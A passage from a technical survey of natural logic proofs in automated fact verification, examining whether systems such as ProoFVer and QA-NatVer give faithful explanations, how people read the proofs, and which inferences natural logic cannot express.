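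One of ProoFVer's errors shows how this assumption can fail. The claim was that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh, but according to the evidence it is a single by DJ Fresh. ProoFVer assigned forward entailment to the pair "is mistakenly attributed" and "is a single by", and the proof ended in "supported" when the correct verdict was "refuted". When Krishna and colleagues removed "mistakenly" from the claim and ran the system again, all the relations stayed the same. The word had no effect on the relation even though it appears in the proof as part of the phrase being compared, and a reader couldn't have learned this from the proof alone.

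The network may also use information that is missing from the proof step. The most important examples are the direct verdict in QA-NatVer and the discarded free-text judgement in Zero-NatVer. In both, the model judges the claim without a proof, and that judgement then influences which proof the reader sees.

### Right verdicts from wrong relations

A spurious proof reaches the right verdict through wrong relations. Such proofs are common because the automaton has only three possible outcomes and many sequences of relations lead to each. ProoFVer uses six relations, so there are 216 possible sequences of three. Of these, 20 end in "supported", 28 in "refuted" and 168 in "not enough information".

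Knowing that "refuted" is the right verdict for the claim about *The Trial* therefore leaves 28 candidate proofs. One of them is alternation, equivalence, equivalence. In that proof, the title *The Trial* excludes itself, and being a novel is the same as being a short story. Longer claims leave more candidates, and with four steps, 96 sequences end in "refuted".

Choosing arbitrarily among training proofs with the right verdict lowered ProoFVer's accuracy to 58.29%. The size of this drop is surprising, because the two candidate proofs that remained for most claims often have the same effect. If one step of a supported claim has no relation yet, the candidates will typically be equivalence and forward entailment. Both keep the automaton in the supported state, so a network that confused only these two relations would still reach the right verdict. Krishna and colleagues don't isolate the cause.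 Arbitrary choices may have given similar pairs of phrases different relations, so the network had no consistent pattern to learn. If so, the higher accuracy of the normal ProoFVer is some evidence that its relations usually depend on the phrases.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the proofs get worse. Feng and colleagues trained versions of their system without the revision step that repairs failed sequences, and without the WordNet suggestions that guide it. They tested the verdicts on SNLI, the general inference dataset, and checked the state after each proof step on a dataset with known correct states. Three graduate students also judged the explanations of 100 examples. They accepted an explanation if the selected phrases were enough to justify the verdict and did not make up the whole sentence.

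| Version | Correct verdicts on SNLI | Correct states | Explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| full system | 87.5% | 52% | 80 of 100 |
| without WordNet suggestions | 87.6% | 44% | 67 of 100 |
| without the revision step | 87.6% | 43% | 68 of 100 |

A developer who looked only at verdicts would see no difference between the three versions. Even the full system got only about half of the states right. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the students measured plausibility. The comparison with known states measured correctness. Neither measured faithfulness, and the argument from construction applies equally to all three versions.

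### Deciding first and filling in the proof afterwards

Feng and colleagues also found a more serious failure when they replaced their language model, GPT-2, with BERT. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, while BERT's representation of every word includes information from the whole input. When BERT assigns the relation for the first phrase of a sentence, it can already use information from the last phrase.

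In one example, the premise is that a biker rides near a fountain, and the sentence to test is "A biker rides next to the ocean". The version with GPT-2 assigned forward entailment to "A biker rides", equivalence to "next to" and alternation to "the ocean", which is a sensible proof that the two sentences contradict each other. The version with BERT reached the same verdict, but it assigned alternation to "A biker rides" and equivalence to the other two phrases. Its proof therefore places the contradiction in "A biker rides", which agrees with the premise.

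The BERT version reached its final verdict at the first step in 82% of the examples the students evaluated, then assigned relations that preserved it. The students accepted only 29 of its 100 explanations, and 28% of its intermediate states were correct.

In this version, the automaton still computes the verdict from the relations, so the proofs are as faithful by construction as those of any other natural logic system. But they mislead the reader about which phrase determined the verdict, because the first relation encodes a decision about the entire sentence and the proof presents it as a fact about two phrases.

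Feng and colleagues chose GPT-2 to prevent this. At each phrase, the model can use only the premise and the part of the sentence it has processed so far, so later phrases can't influence the relation. It also can't safely leave the decision to the last phrase, because it can't identify which phrase is last. Earlier phrases can still influence the relation, so the separation is incomplete. When the researchers hid those too, accuracy on SNLI fell from 87.5% to 75.9%, partly because hiding them disrupted what GPT-2 had previously learned.

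ProoFVer's model has the whole claim available from the first step, so its design doesn't rule out the same behaviour. Its training makes this behaviour less likely, because the model learned from complete proofs that assign particular relations to particular phrases. Krishna and colleagues report no direct test for it.

### Looking for the relations inside a network

Several studies have examined whether neural networks compute relations between phrases. They mostly used classifiers that give a verdict without writing a proof, so they don't test the fact-checking systems directly. But those systems rely on language models for the same judgements, including how "not" changes a relation.

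*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced MoNLI, the dataset Feng and colleagues later used to test downward contexts. Each of its 2,678 examples pairs two sentences that differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. In 1,202 examples the noun is in the scope of "not", as in "The three children are not holding plants". This entails that they are not holding flowers, but the reverse inference fails.

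BERT, trained on SNLI, correctly answered 94.4% of the MoNLI examples without "not" and 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would have given about 50%, so BERT was answering almost every negated example as if "not" were absent. It had learned which noun was more general but had not learned projection. SNLI has only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences, but adding about 18,000 such examples from another dataset made almost no difference. After training on some of the negated MoNLI examples, BERT got 90.0% right on negated examples whose nouns had not appeared in that training.

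BERT could still reach this accuracy by some other method, so Geiger and colleagues looked inside the network for the relation between the two nouns. A simple algorithm solves every MoNLI example by finding this relation and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". If BERT works this way, some part of it must store the relation, and the rest of the network must use that stored relation.

People commonly search for information stored in a network with a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the information from the network's internal values. Probes could predict the noun relation at nearly all of the 36 places the researchers examined, but a network may contain information it never uses.

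To test whether BERT used the relation, the researchers copied internal values from one example into another. Suppose BERT is given a negated example in which "trees" becomes "elms", and the correct answer is entailment. The researchers replace the values at one place in BERT with those from an example in which "pugs" becomes "dogs". If that place stores the relation between the nouns, the swap reverses it, and BERT's answer should change to neutral.

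They made about seven million such swaps at the most promising place, one for every pair of examples. In four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, every swap within the group had the predicted effect. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups of more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth. BERT seems to store the relation and use it for the examples in these four groups.

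But the largest group makes up less than 4% of the dataset. Geiger and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that BERT lacks the relation elsewhere. They tested only one place exhaustively, BERT may store the relation in different places for different examples, and their search could have missed larger groups.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) extended this method to sentences with several quantifiers, negations and modifiers. One example pairs the contradictory sentences "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A program based on natural logic computed the correct answers by combining relations between phrases, step by step, into a relation between the sentences. BERT reached 88.50% on this test, while an older kind of network reached 46.32%. A network built to follow the program's steps had reached 80.21%.

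In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the researchers then swapped internal values to check whether BERT computed the program's intermediate relations, such as the relation between the objects of the two sentences. They found that BERT partially follows the structure of the natural logic program, but the older network doesn't. They relied on swaps because a probe can find information that plays no part in the output, as it does in a small network the paper describes.

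*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes training a network on such swaps as well as on correct answers, to make it represent the relation between phrases fully instead of partially. In a system that writes proofs, this training could strengthen the connection between the phrases and the chosen relation, which the automaton can't guarantee.

*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023) examines how features of the input affect a model's verdict. It uses NLI-XY, a dataset by Rozanova and colleagues that separately labels whether each example's context is upward or downward and how the words that differ are related. A model that reasons as natural logic describes should respond to both features. The study notes that large inference models have often failed on downward contexts, which fits the MoNLI results.

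A network can learn relations between nouns from ordinary training data and still apply them wrongly after "not", so a relation in a simple upward context deserves more trust than one that depends on a negation, unless the training included similar negations. These findings do not establish that a particular relation in a proof came from the phrases beside it.

### When background knowledge interferes

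A network can also produce the correct conclusion without comparing the meanings of the phrases. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 completes the syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which in natural logic is a chain of two forward entailments. They measured how much higher the model scored the correct answer, C, than the wrong answer, B.

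Kim and colleagues located the parts of the network responsible for the answer by changing a term in the input and then restoring the network's original internal values one part at a time. Early parts favour B, because the words "A are B" have already appeared in the text. Other parts detect that B occurs twice, and one part then suppresses B. Later parts carry C to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the answer. Kim and colleagues contrast this process, in which the network corrects its tendency to repeat the first premise, with the way a human expert would apply a rule of inference.

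When the terms were letters, disabling this circuit lowered the model's performance, and the circuit alone was enough to restore it. When the terms were ordinary words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was no longer enough if a premise was false, as in "All people are blond". Kim and colleagues concluded that other parts of the network bring in knowledge about the world.

They confirmed this by changing the first term of the syllogism, which shouldn't affect whether C or B is the right answer. With letters, the model's preference for the correct answer stayed the same on average. With words, it fell by 0.66 on the researchers' scale, although the effect varied widely between examples.

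The model was also much better at some forms of syllogism than others. It reached at least 60% accuracy on only 4 of the 15 forms tested, and all 4 had only affirmative premises. On one form with a negative premise, accuracy was 4%. So a model that handles containment well may still fail on proofs that need exclusion, whether alternation or negation.

The version of GPT-2 used here has 345 million parameters and dates from 2019. Kim and colleagues found similar mechanisms in some other small models, but the results may not hold for much larger ones. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 more recent models on syllogisms where logic and background beliefs agree and on syllogisms where they conflict. Twelve did better when the two agreed. The difference was less than 2 percentage points in the best models and up to 46.9 points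 in weaker ones.

In fact verification, the verdict should depend on the given evidence rather than on the model's background knowledge. Suppose the only evidence is that Kafka wrote *The Trial*. A model that learned in training that the book is a novel might still assign alternation to "is a short story". ProoFVer would have to copy some phrase from the evidence into that step, so the proof would appear to rest on the evidence. A careful reader could notice that the phrase doesn't justify the relation. But if the evidence also mentioned the genre, the proof would look correct, and a reader couldn't tell whether the relation came from the evidence or from training.

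### Comparison with written reasoning

Language models can also explain an answer by writing their reasoning in ordinary text before giving the answer. This text can express far more than the seven relations of natural logic, but no fixed rule computes the answer from the steps in the text.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of reasoning on syllogisms by asking models to analyse each premise step by step and then say whether the argument was valid. A program extracted the answer by looking for phrases such as "final answer" or "therefore" followed by "valid" or "invalid". If it found none, it searched the last 200 characters for either word. The extracted answer therefore depends on the model's concluding words, whether or not the earlier steps support them. The verdict automaton, by contrast, reads the relation in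 every step.

The written reasoning often had the same bias towards believable conclusions as answers given directly. In one case, the model's reasoning described an invalid syllogism about birds and cows as a classic example of a valid argument. According to the study, the model had confused validity with the fact that birds are not cows. This pattern appeared consistently when belief and logic conflicted. In such cases, the text gives logical-sounding reasons for an answer that came from background belief, so readers who trust those reasons are misled about what produced the answer.

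Natural logic proofs can fail in a similar way, as the BERT version's early decisions show, but they can fail in fewer ways. With written reasoning, the steps may not reflect how the model read the input, and the answer may not follow from the steps. The second problem can't occur in a natural logic proof because the answer always follows from the steps, so only the choice of phrases and relations remains in doubt.

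Written explanations can still carry some information about the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured their faithfulness by replacing internal values in the model, and had GPT-4o rate their plausibility. The two scores were positively correlated on both datasets in the comparison, though the paper urges caution because the sample was small. A convincing explanation may therefore be somewhat more likely to be faithful, but this is far from guaranteed.

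Researchers can also test whether a model's behaviour agrees with its explanation. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) rewrite the input according to the explanation and check whether the model's new answer fits. If a model accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is that the dog is an animal, the model should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". If the model rejects a sentence and the explanation is that one thing is not another, it should accept the sentence when the first is replaced with the second. In their experiments, the test score changed when they deliberately spoiled explanations by withholding part of the explanation generator's input.

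The same idea would work for the uncertain part of a natural logic proof. In the example about *The Trial*, the refutation rests on the difference between "is a short story" and "is a novel". If we change the claim to "*The Trial* is a novel by Franz Kafka", the middle relation should become equivalence and the verdict "supported". If the network still assigned alternation, the difference between the phrases could not have determined the relation. Passing the test would make the explanation more credible without proving it, because a network that used stored knowledge of the book's genre would pass too. Keeping the original claim and changing the evidence to "is a short story" would help separate these cases. A network that relied on the evidence would then assign equivalence, while one that relied on stored knowledge would not.

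## Do the proofs help people predict and judge a system's decisions?

Anyone who knows the verdict automaton can always read the verdict off a proof, but most people who receive a proof as an explanation don't know the automaton. Krishna and colleagues and Aly and colleagues therefore tested their proofs on people who had never studied natural logic. Both used forward prediction, in which a person sees the explanation and guesses what the system decided.

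### Guessing the verdict from the proof

In the ProoFVer study by Krishna and colleagues, 15 participants each saw 24 of 60 claims. Half of the claims each participant saw came with ProoFVer's proof and the evidence sentences its phrases came from, and half came with only the five evidence sentences the system had retrieved. Three people judged each claim in each form, for a total of 360 judgements. Participants saw short English labels instead of the relations. Equivalence became "Equivalent Spans", reverse entailment became "Incomplete Evidence", and alternation became "Evidence span contradicts the claim span".

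| System's verdict | Correct guesses with the proof | Correct guesses with the evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| supported | 91.67% | 73.33% |
| refuted | 86.67% | 70.00% |
| not enough information | 66.67% | 65.00% |
| all claims | 81.67% | 69.44% |

The proofs helped participants guess the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" but made almost no difference for "not enough information", which they guessed correctly 40 times out of 60 with the proof and 39 times without it. Krishna and colleagues found that participants often filled gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge and so chose "supported" or "refuted".

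The English labels may also have contributed, because they don't show that one unrelated pair is enough to leave the claim undecided. A reader who saw three equivalent pairs and one unrelated pair in the proof about Prague Castle might conclude that the evidence mostly supports the claim. Knowing the automaton would prevent this mistake, but the researchers wanted to test the proofs without it.

The 12-point overall gain is hard to attribute to the proofs alone. The label for negation contains the word "refutes", so a participant could often guess the verdict from the label without following the proof. Each proof also came with only the sentences it used, so participants had less irrelevant text to read when they saw one. A third condition with those sentences and no proof would have shown how much of the gain came from the shorter text. ProoFVer and two neural classifiers agreed on the verdict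 for all 60 claims, so the study doesn't cover claims on which systems disagree.

The QA-NatVer study by Aly and colleagues was smaller, with six participants, 20 claims and 120 judgements. Participants guessed the verdict from the proof alone, and were right 90% of the time with QA-NatVer's proofs and 76.9% with ProoFVer's. The study had no group that saw only the evidence, so it can't show how much either kind of proof helped.

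The participants also rated each proof's plausibility on a five-point scale. QA-NatVer's proofs averaged 4.61. ProoFVer's averaged 4.16, even though annotators had judged more than a third of the relations in them wrong. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a proof is sound.

The participants in both studies had technical training. ProoFVer's were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and industry researchers in computing fields, and QA-NatVer's were graduate students in computer science or linguistics. Readers without such training may find the proofs harder to follow.

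Forward prediction also doesn't test whether people can tell that a verdict is wrong. ProoFVer wrongly gave the verdict "supported" to the claim that "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh. A participant who guessed "supported" from that proof would have been marked correct. Forward prediction doesn't test how the network chose the relations either. A proof that encodes the whole decision in its first relation, like those of the BERT version, could help people predict the verdict just as well.

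Neither study reports separate results for claims about numbers, quantities or time. Both papers describe numerical and temporal reasoning as beyond natural logic, so these prediction rates are little evidence of how well people would understand proofs of such claims.

### Overlap with the words that matter

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether ProoFVer's proofs pick out the evidence words that people would consider decisive, which researchers call the rationale. They used 300 FEVER claims and took the rationales from the logs of FEVER's annotators. The rationale was a phrase that an annotator had removed from a Wikipedia fact to create the claim, provided the phrase also appeared in the evidence. For example, one claim is that "the grave digger" selected *No Country for Old Men* as the best film of 2007. The annotator had replaced "National Board of Review", so those words are the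 rationale.

For ProoFVer, the researchers took the evidence phrases in the proof, dropped those with the equivalence relation, and removed words that also appeared in the claim. For the two classifiers, they took the evidence words with the highest attention weights. They tried several cutoffs for each claim and kept the one that best matched the rationale, which favoured the classifiers. They calculated an F-score, which falls if a system misses words in the rationale or adds extra ones. ProoFVer scored 93.28, and the classifiers scored 87.61 and 86.42.

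ProoFVer had an advantage of its own, however, because Krishna and colleagues had used the same kind of annotation log to build its training proofs. The model had therefore learned to assign the decisive relation to the words an annotator had altered, which is what the test measures. The result shows that ProoFVer usually finds the altered part of a FEVER claim, but claims from other sources have no such part. The test also doesn't check whether the relation is correct, beyond distinguishing equivalence from the other relations.

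### Which steps people find hard to check

To check a proof, a reader has to judge each relation, and psychological research suggests that some are much harder to judge than others. In 2003, the linguist Bart Geurts proposed that the difficulty of an inference with quantifiers depends on the length of its proof in a natural logic and the difficulty of each step. Sippel and Szymanik (2018), in *Monotonicity and the Complexity of Reasoning with Quantifiers*, refined this idea. To predict the percentage of people who get an inference right, they start at 100 and subtract points for each step. They subtract 10 points for an ordinary upward or downward replacement, 30 for one involving "not all", and 60 for weakening "all" to "some".

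For example, "all M are P" and "some M are S" entail "some S are P". The proof swaps the terms of the second premise, which subtracts 5 points, and then replaces M with the more general P. The predicted success rate is 85%, and the rate in experiments was 89%. Across 24 syllogisms, the predictions correlated at 0.96 with people's results. But Sippel and Szymanik acknowledge that they had little direct evidence for the number of points each step subtracts, and other theories also predict that the same syllogisms are difficult. The close fit therefore doesn't show that people reason in natural logic steps.

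The effect of downward contexts is clearer in an experiment that Geurts and Frans van der Slik published in 2005. Sippel and Szymanik reproduce its results. Participants judged inferences from sentences with two quantifiers, such as "Every A played against more than two B". If all B are C, this sentence implies that every A played against more than two C.

| First quantifier | Second quantifier | Success rate |
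|---|---|---|
| at least | more than | 96% |
| every | more than | 91% |
| no | fewer than | 73% |
| every | fewer than | 71% |
| no | more than | 53% |
| at most | more than | 38% |
| at most | fewer than | 36% |

People did best when both quantifiers created upward contexts. The number of reversals doesn't fully explain the success rates. "No" with "fewer than" and "at most" with "fewer than" both involve two reversals, but the success rate was twice as high for the pair with "no".

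A proof can make such a step look wrong even when it is right. Suppose the evidence is "No animal was fed" and the claim is "No dog was fed". A system that pairs "animal" with "dog" and correctly accounts for "no" will mark the relation as forward entailment, for which the label in the ProoFVer study would be "Claim span follows from evidence span". On its own, this label seems false, because an animal need not be a dog. The reader has to remember the "no" and reverse the direction, which is the kind of reasoning people find hard.

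Familiar cues in a sentence may not help people judge inferences either. Words such as "ever" and "any" typically appear in downward contexts, as in "None of the books have ever been borrowed". In *The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*, Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree expected these words to help people recognise valid inferences from a general term to a more specific one. They found no such benefit in three experiments, and the words slowed people's reading of the inference.

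People find downward quantifiers, such as "fewer than half", somewhat harder even when they don't have to draw inferences between sentences with two quantifiers. In *Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect*, Schlotterbeck, Ramotowska and colleagues (2020) asked 72 people to check sentences about "more than half" or "fewer than half" of a group against a stated percentage. Accuracy was 97.7% for "more than half", with an average response time of 926 milliseconds, and 92.3% for "fewer than half", with an average of 1,110 milliseconds. A second experiment with pictures of coloured dots found a similar difference.

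Researchers disagree about the cause. People may need an extra step to reverse the answer, or they may find "fewer than half" a less natural description. Schlotterbeck and colleagues found support for both explanations. Agmon, Loewenstein and Grodzinsky (2019), in *Measuring the Cognitive Cost of Downward Monotonicity by Controlling for Negative Polarity*, point out that a delay with "few" could come from either of two properties. "Few" is the negative counterpart of "many", as "small" is of "large", but unlike "small", it also reverses entailment.

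Some language models have trouble with the same quantifiers. Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, gave models 20 labelled examples of an unnamed quantifier and asked them to classify a new case. OLMo-2-32B was right 90.6% of the time when the quantifier was "more than half" and 44.2% of the time when it was "less than half". When the question named the quantifier, accuracy was almost equal, at 92.2% and 90.2%. Claims normally name their quantifiers, so this smaller gap is more relevant to fact verification. But BERT failed on the negated MoNLI examples even though they contained the word "not". A reader checking a proof may therefore be least reliable on some of the steps where the model is also most likely to be wrong.

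### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

People who use a fact-checking system have to decide whether to accept its verdict. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision with explanations in ordinary text, not natural logic proofs. Each of the 208 non-expert participants saw eight claims with a language model's verdicts, half of which were wrong. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two evidence documents behind each verdict.

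| Group | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| verdict explained | 76.09% | 39.49% | 57% |
| uncertainty explained | 71.43% | 32.14% | 55% |
| no explanation | 72.83% | 35.51% | 83% |

The groups showed no statistically significant difference in how often they used the verdicts. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare verdict and score, but the explanations did not measurably help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. They also opened the evidence less often when they had an explanation. Overall, participants most often said they based their decisions on the evidence (67.8% of cases).

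A natural logic proof might work better than these explanations because it places phrases from the evidence next to the claim. But it could discourage people from reading the full source, and the phrases alone can mislead. Neither the ProoFVer study nor the QA-NatVer study measured whether proofs help people reject wrong verdicts. An experiment like this one could measure that if it included proofs as a condition.

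### What fact-checkers ask for

Professional fact-checkers have to justify their verdicts to editors and readers, so they need explanations that do more than help them predict a system's output. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews with ten fact-checkers from five continents. They wanted to trace how a system reached its verdict and see which parts of the evidence it relied on. They also wanted it to explain why it was uncertain and what information was missing.

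A natural logic proof meets some of these needs. It links each part of the claim to a phrase in the evidence, and a reader can follow the steps from the relations to the verdict. One Polish fact-checker described a similar standard for published summaries, in which the listed arguments must fully justify the conclusion. If they don't, the team keeps working on the article. When a proof ends in "not enough information", the step that caused that verdict can show a fact-checker which part of the claim needs more evidence.

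But much of a fact-checker's work happens before the proof begins. The fact-checkers interviewed wanted to know which sources a system had searched, how it had searched them and why it treated them as reliable. A proof contains none of this information. Fact-checkers also prefer primary sources such as official records and raw data, while ProoFVer and QA-NatVer mostly work with Wikipedia sentences. A proof also gives no reasons for uncertainty, and a numerical score would not be enough, as one fact-checker showed by asking, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?"

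The three verdicts are also too coarse for many claims that fact-checkers handle. Fact-checkers told the interviewers that half-true claims were harder to explain than completely false ones because they need more context. If a claim gives the right author for a book but the wrong genre, the automaton returns "refuted" for the whole claim because it has no verdict for partly true claims. The individual steps in the proof still show which part was right. Claims that mislead by leaving out important context are harder to handle. The rules that Krishna and colleagues used to build training proofs allow a step that inserts evidence with no counterpart in the claim, but they normally label that step forward entailment, which leaves a supported claim supported.

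The fact-checkers disagreed about whether explanations had to be faithful. Some wanted an explanation they could easily understand and pass on to readers, even if it didn't reflect how the tool worked. Others worried that such an explanation might be unreliable, and one asked whether the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". A natural logic proof would settle this worry only for the step from relations to verdict.

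## What can natural logic not prove even when no number or date is involved?

The rule that turns relations into a verdict is easy to check, but natural logic can't handle many simple inferences because each proof step only compares two phrases as sets, and the verdict automaton keeps only one of three states between steps.

The sentences "the parcel is in the hall or the kitchen" and "the parcel is not in the hall" together entail that the parcel is in the kitchen, but neither does so alone. A natural logic proof edits one sentence until it becomes another, so it has no general way to combine two premises. MacCartney and Manning list this among the main limitations of their method. When they tested NatLog on FraCaS, they left out the problems with several premises, which make up about 44% of the suite.

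Premises of the form "all A are B" have a workaround. A program can store "all men are mortal" as a forward entailment from "man" to "mortal", then turn "Socrates is a man" into "Socrates is mortal" with a single edit.

The fact-checking systems can take phrases from several evidence sentences, but each claim phrase gets only one relation. *TabVer* gives the example of a chain from "cat" to "dog" to "poodle", which its proofs can't assign to a single phrase. If a phrase depends on several pieces of evidence, the network has to combine them before assigning the relation, and the proof doesn't show how.

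Natural logic also lacks variables, which let a proof introduce an individual and refer to it later. And it lacks functions, which take one or more inputs and return an output, as addition does with numbers, so it can't do arithmetic on quantities or dates.

### "Not all birds fly"

"Not all birds fly" and "some birds do not fly" mean the same thing, by De Morgan's laws for quantifiers. The second follows from the first in a short proof that uses a variable. If not all birds fly, at least one bird doesn't, which we can call b. Since b is a bird and doesn't fly, some birds do not fly.

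A natural logic proof needs three edits to turn one sentence into the other: deleting the first "not", replacing "all" with "some", and inserting "not" before "fly".

| Sentence reached | Edit | Relation after projection | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not all birds fly | (start) | | supported |
| All birds fly | delete "not" | negation | refuted |
| Some birds fly | "all" becomes "some" | forward entailment | not enough information |
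| Some birds do not fly | insert "not" | cover | not enough information |

Each relation in the table is correct, but the proof gets stuck at the second edit. The full calculus of seven relations does little better than the automaton. It rules out negation and alternation between the first and last sentences, but any of the other five relations could still hold.

Changing the order of the edits doesn't help. If the proof deletes the first "not" and then inserts the second, it passes through "all birds do not fly", meaning none do. This sentence and "all birds fly" are in alternation, which also moves the automaton from refuted to "not enough information". The four orders that start with a different edit get stuck immediately. For example, replacing "all" with "some" while the first "not" is still there produces "no birds fly", which is stronger than the evidence.

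The three edits preserve the meaning only when taken together. Natural logic must assign a relation to each edit separately, and by the time the last edit restores the meaning, the automaton has lost the information it needs.

### Hiding the hard part in one step

A fact-checking system can still reach the right verdict on this example. *TabVer* describes a proof that pairs "some do not" in the claim with "not all" in the evidence, "birds" with "birds" and "fly" with "fly". All three pairs are equivalent, so the verdict is "supported".

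This proof is correct, but it leaves out the only difficult part of the inference. A reader who doubts that "not all" and "some do not" are equivalent learns only that the system treated them as equivalent. *TabVer* acknowledges that its proofs are therefore not always comprehensive explanations.

The same method works for any inference that the language model can judge correctly. In the extreme case, a system could treat the whole claim as one phrase and the whole evidence as another, and the single relation between them would just restate the verdict. Larger phrases let a system handle more claims but move more of the reasoning into the network. QA-NatVer makes this tradeoff when it merges neighbouring phrases to improve its accuracy.

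### Errors that cancel out

A proof can also reach the wrong verdict when the relation assigned at each step looks reasonable. In one error that Krishna and colleagues report, ProoFVer checked the claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy". The evidence describes it as a comedy drama, so the claim is false. ProoFVer paired "is neither a drama" with "drama" and "nor comedy" with "comedy", and assigned negation to both pairs. The first negation moved the automaton to refuted, and the second moved it back to supported.

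Two negations should cancel when one applies to the other, as in "it is not true that *Psych* is not a drama". In "neither a drama nor comedy", one applies to "drama" and the other to "comedy", and the claim is wrong about both.

Projection alone would not fix this proof. "*Psych* is a drama and a comedy" and "*Psych* is not a drama but is a comedy" can't both be true, but both are false if *Psych* is not a comedy, so the relation between them is alternation, not negation. The second change also produces an alternation, and combining two alternations gives "not enough information".

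The calculus can refute the claim if the proof first drops the part of the evidence it doesn't need:

| Sentence reached | Edit | Relation after projection | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psych* is a drama and a comedy | (start) | | supported |
| *Psych* is a drama | delete "and a comedy" | forward entailment | supported |
| *Psych* is not a drama | insert "not" | negation | refuted |
| *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy | add "nor a comedy" | reverse entailment | refuted |

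This error therefore comes from how ProoFVer writes its proofs. It goes through the claim from left to right and compares each phrase with the evidence once, so it can't drop "comedy" from the evidence and add "nor a comedy" later. It could have avoided the error by treating "is neither a drama nor comedy" as one phrase, but this would again hide the reasoning.

*TabVer* also points out a similar problem with two alternations. If the claim is "*The Trial* is a short story by Thomas Mann" and the evidence is that it is a novel by Kafka, both the genre and the author are wrong. The proof again ends in "not enough information", even though either error alone would have refuted the claim.

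Negations and similar words are much more common in some kinds of text than in others. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, used a program to find sentences containing words that create non-upward contexts. These sentences made up about 6% of the sentences to be judged in part of SNLI, but 33% in part of the more varied MNLI. Deciding which words to count is difficult because linguists disagree about how to classify "only" and "many".

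### The order of the steps

The order of the phrases in a claim can also change the verdict. *TabVer* gives the example of the claim "In 2018, Ortegal had three municipalities and a population larger than 12,000". The evidence table lists four municipalities with a total population of 12,238, so the claim is wrong about the number of municipalities but right about the population.

| Order of the claim | Relations | Verdict |
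|---|---|---|
| municipalities, then population | equivalence, alternation, forward entailment | not enough information |
| population, then municipalities | equivalence, forward entailment, alternation | refuted |

Both versions of the claim mean the same thing and are false for the same reason. But the automaton's refuted state doesn't record which part of the claim caused the conflict. The forward entailment for the population therefore moves the automaton to "not enough information", even though the number of municipalities is wrong.

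The same problem occurs without numbers. The claim "*The Trial* is a short story by a European writer" produces the same sequence, because "short story" conflicts with "novel" and "by a European writer" is more general than "by Kafka". *TabVer* reduces the problem by splitting claims into separate statements and trying larger phrases.

Order can matter even when a proof uses projection. *From Natural Logic to Natural Reasoning* (Karttunen, 2015) discusses an inference from "James Dean refused to move without blue jeans" to "Dean didn't dance without trousers". Natural logic can prove this by first deleting "refused to", which gives "James Dean moved without blue jeans". Refusing to do something excludes doing it, so the relation is alternation and the proof's state becomes refuted. Inserting "didn't" then returns the state to supported, and it stays supported when "move" is replaced with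 "dance" and "blue jeans" with "trousers".

Inserting "not" first gives "James Dean refused not to move without blue jeans". This edit is an alternation because the sentences before and after it cannot both be true. Deleting "refused to" is then another alternation, so the proof ends without a verdict.

MacCartney and Manning found that different orders usually give the same result, and at worst a less informative one. They can't guarantee that the method never gives a wrong result, since words with unusual properties could in principle make two orders give contradictory results, but they know of no such words in any natural language.

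### Modifiers and hidden assumptions

Natural logic programs usually assume that adding a modifier makes a phrase more specific. Red cars are cars, and singing off-key is a kind of singing. But some adjectives are non-subsective, meaning that the noun may not apply to what the whole phrase describes. A fake diamond is not a diamond, and an alleged spy may or may not be a spy.

The seven relations can represent these cases. "Fake diamond" and "diamond" are in alternation, as are "former student" and "student", while "alleged spy" and "spy" are independent. But it is hard to know when the usual assumption, that an adjective and noun together entail the noun alone, fails. MacCartney and Manning say they have no complete classification of the exceptions. A program that followed the assumption would wrongly return "supported" for the claim "she is a student" when the evidence is "she is a former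 student".

A language model may know what "former" means without such a classification, but ProoFVer learned from proofs that relied partly on that assumption. Its training rules for inserted and deleted phrases make an exception only for negation words. Krishna and colleagues added words that express negative sentiment to their list of negation words, which catches some exceptions. But a neutral word such as "former" can also make two phrases exclude each other, and a negative word doesn't always do so.

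The adverb in "mistakenly attributed", which had no effect on ProoFVer's verdict about "Hot Right Now", causes a different problem. Songs mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh are still attributed to him, so the adverb makes the phrase more specific. But it also implies that the song is not by DJ Fresh. "Is mistakenly attributed to" and "is a single by" therefore exclude each other, and the correct relation is alternation. Natural logic can record this relation but can't derive it from the separate words, so the result depends on whether the network takes the adverb into account.

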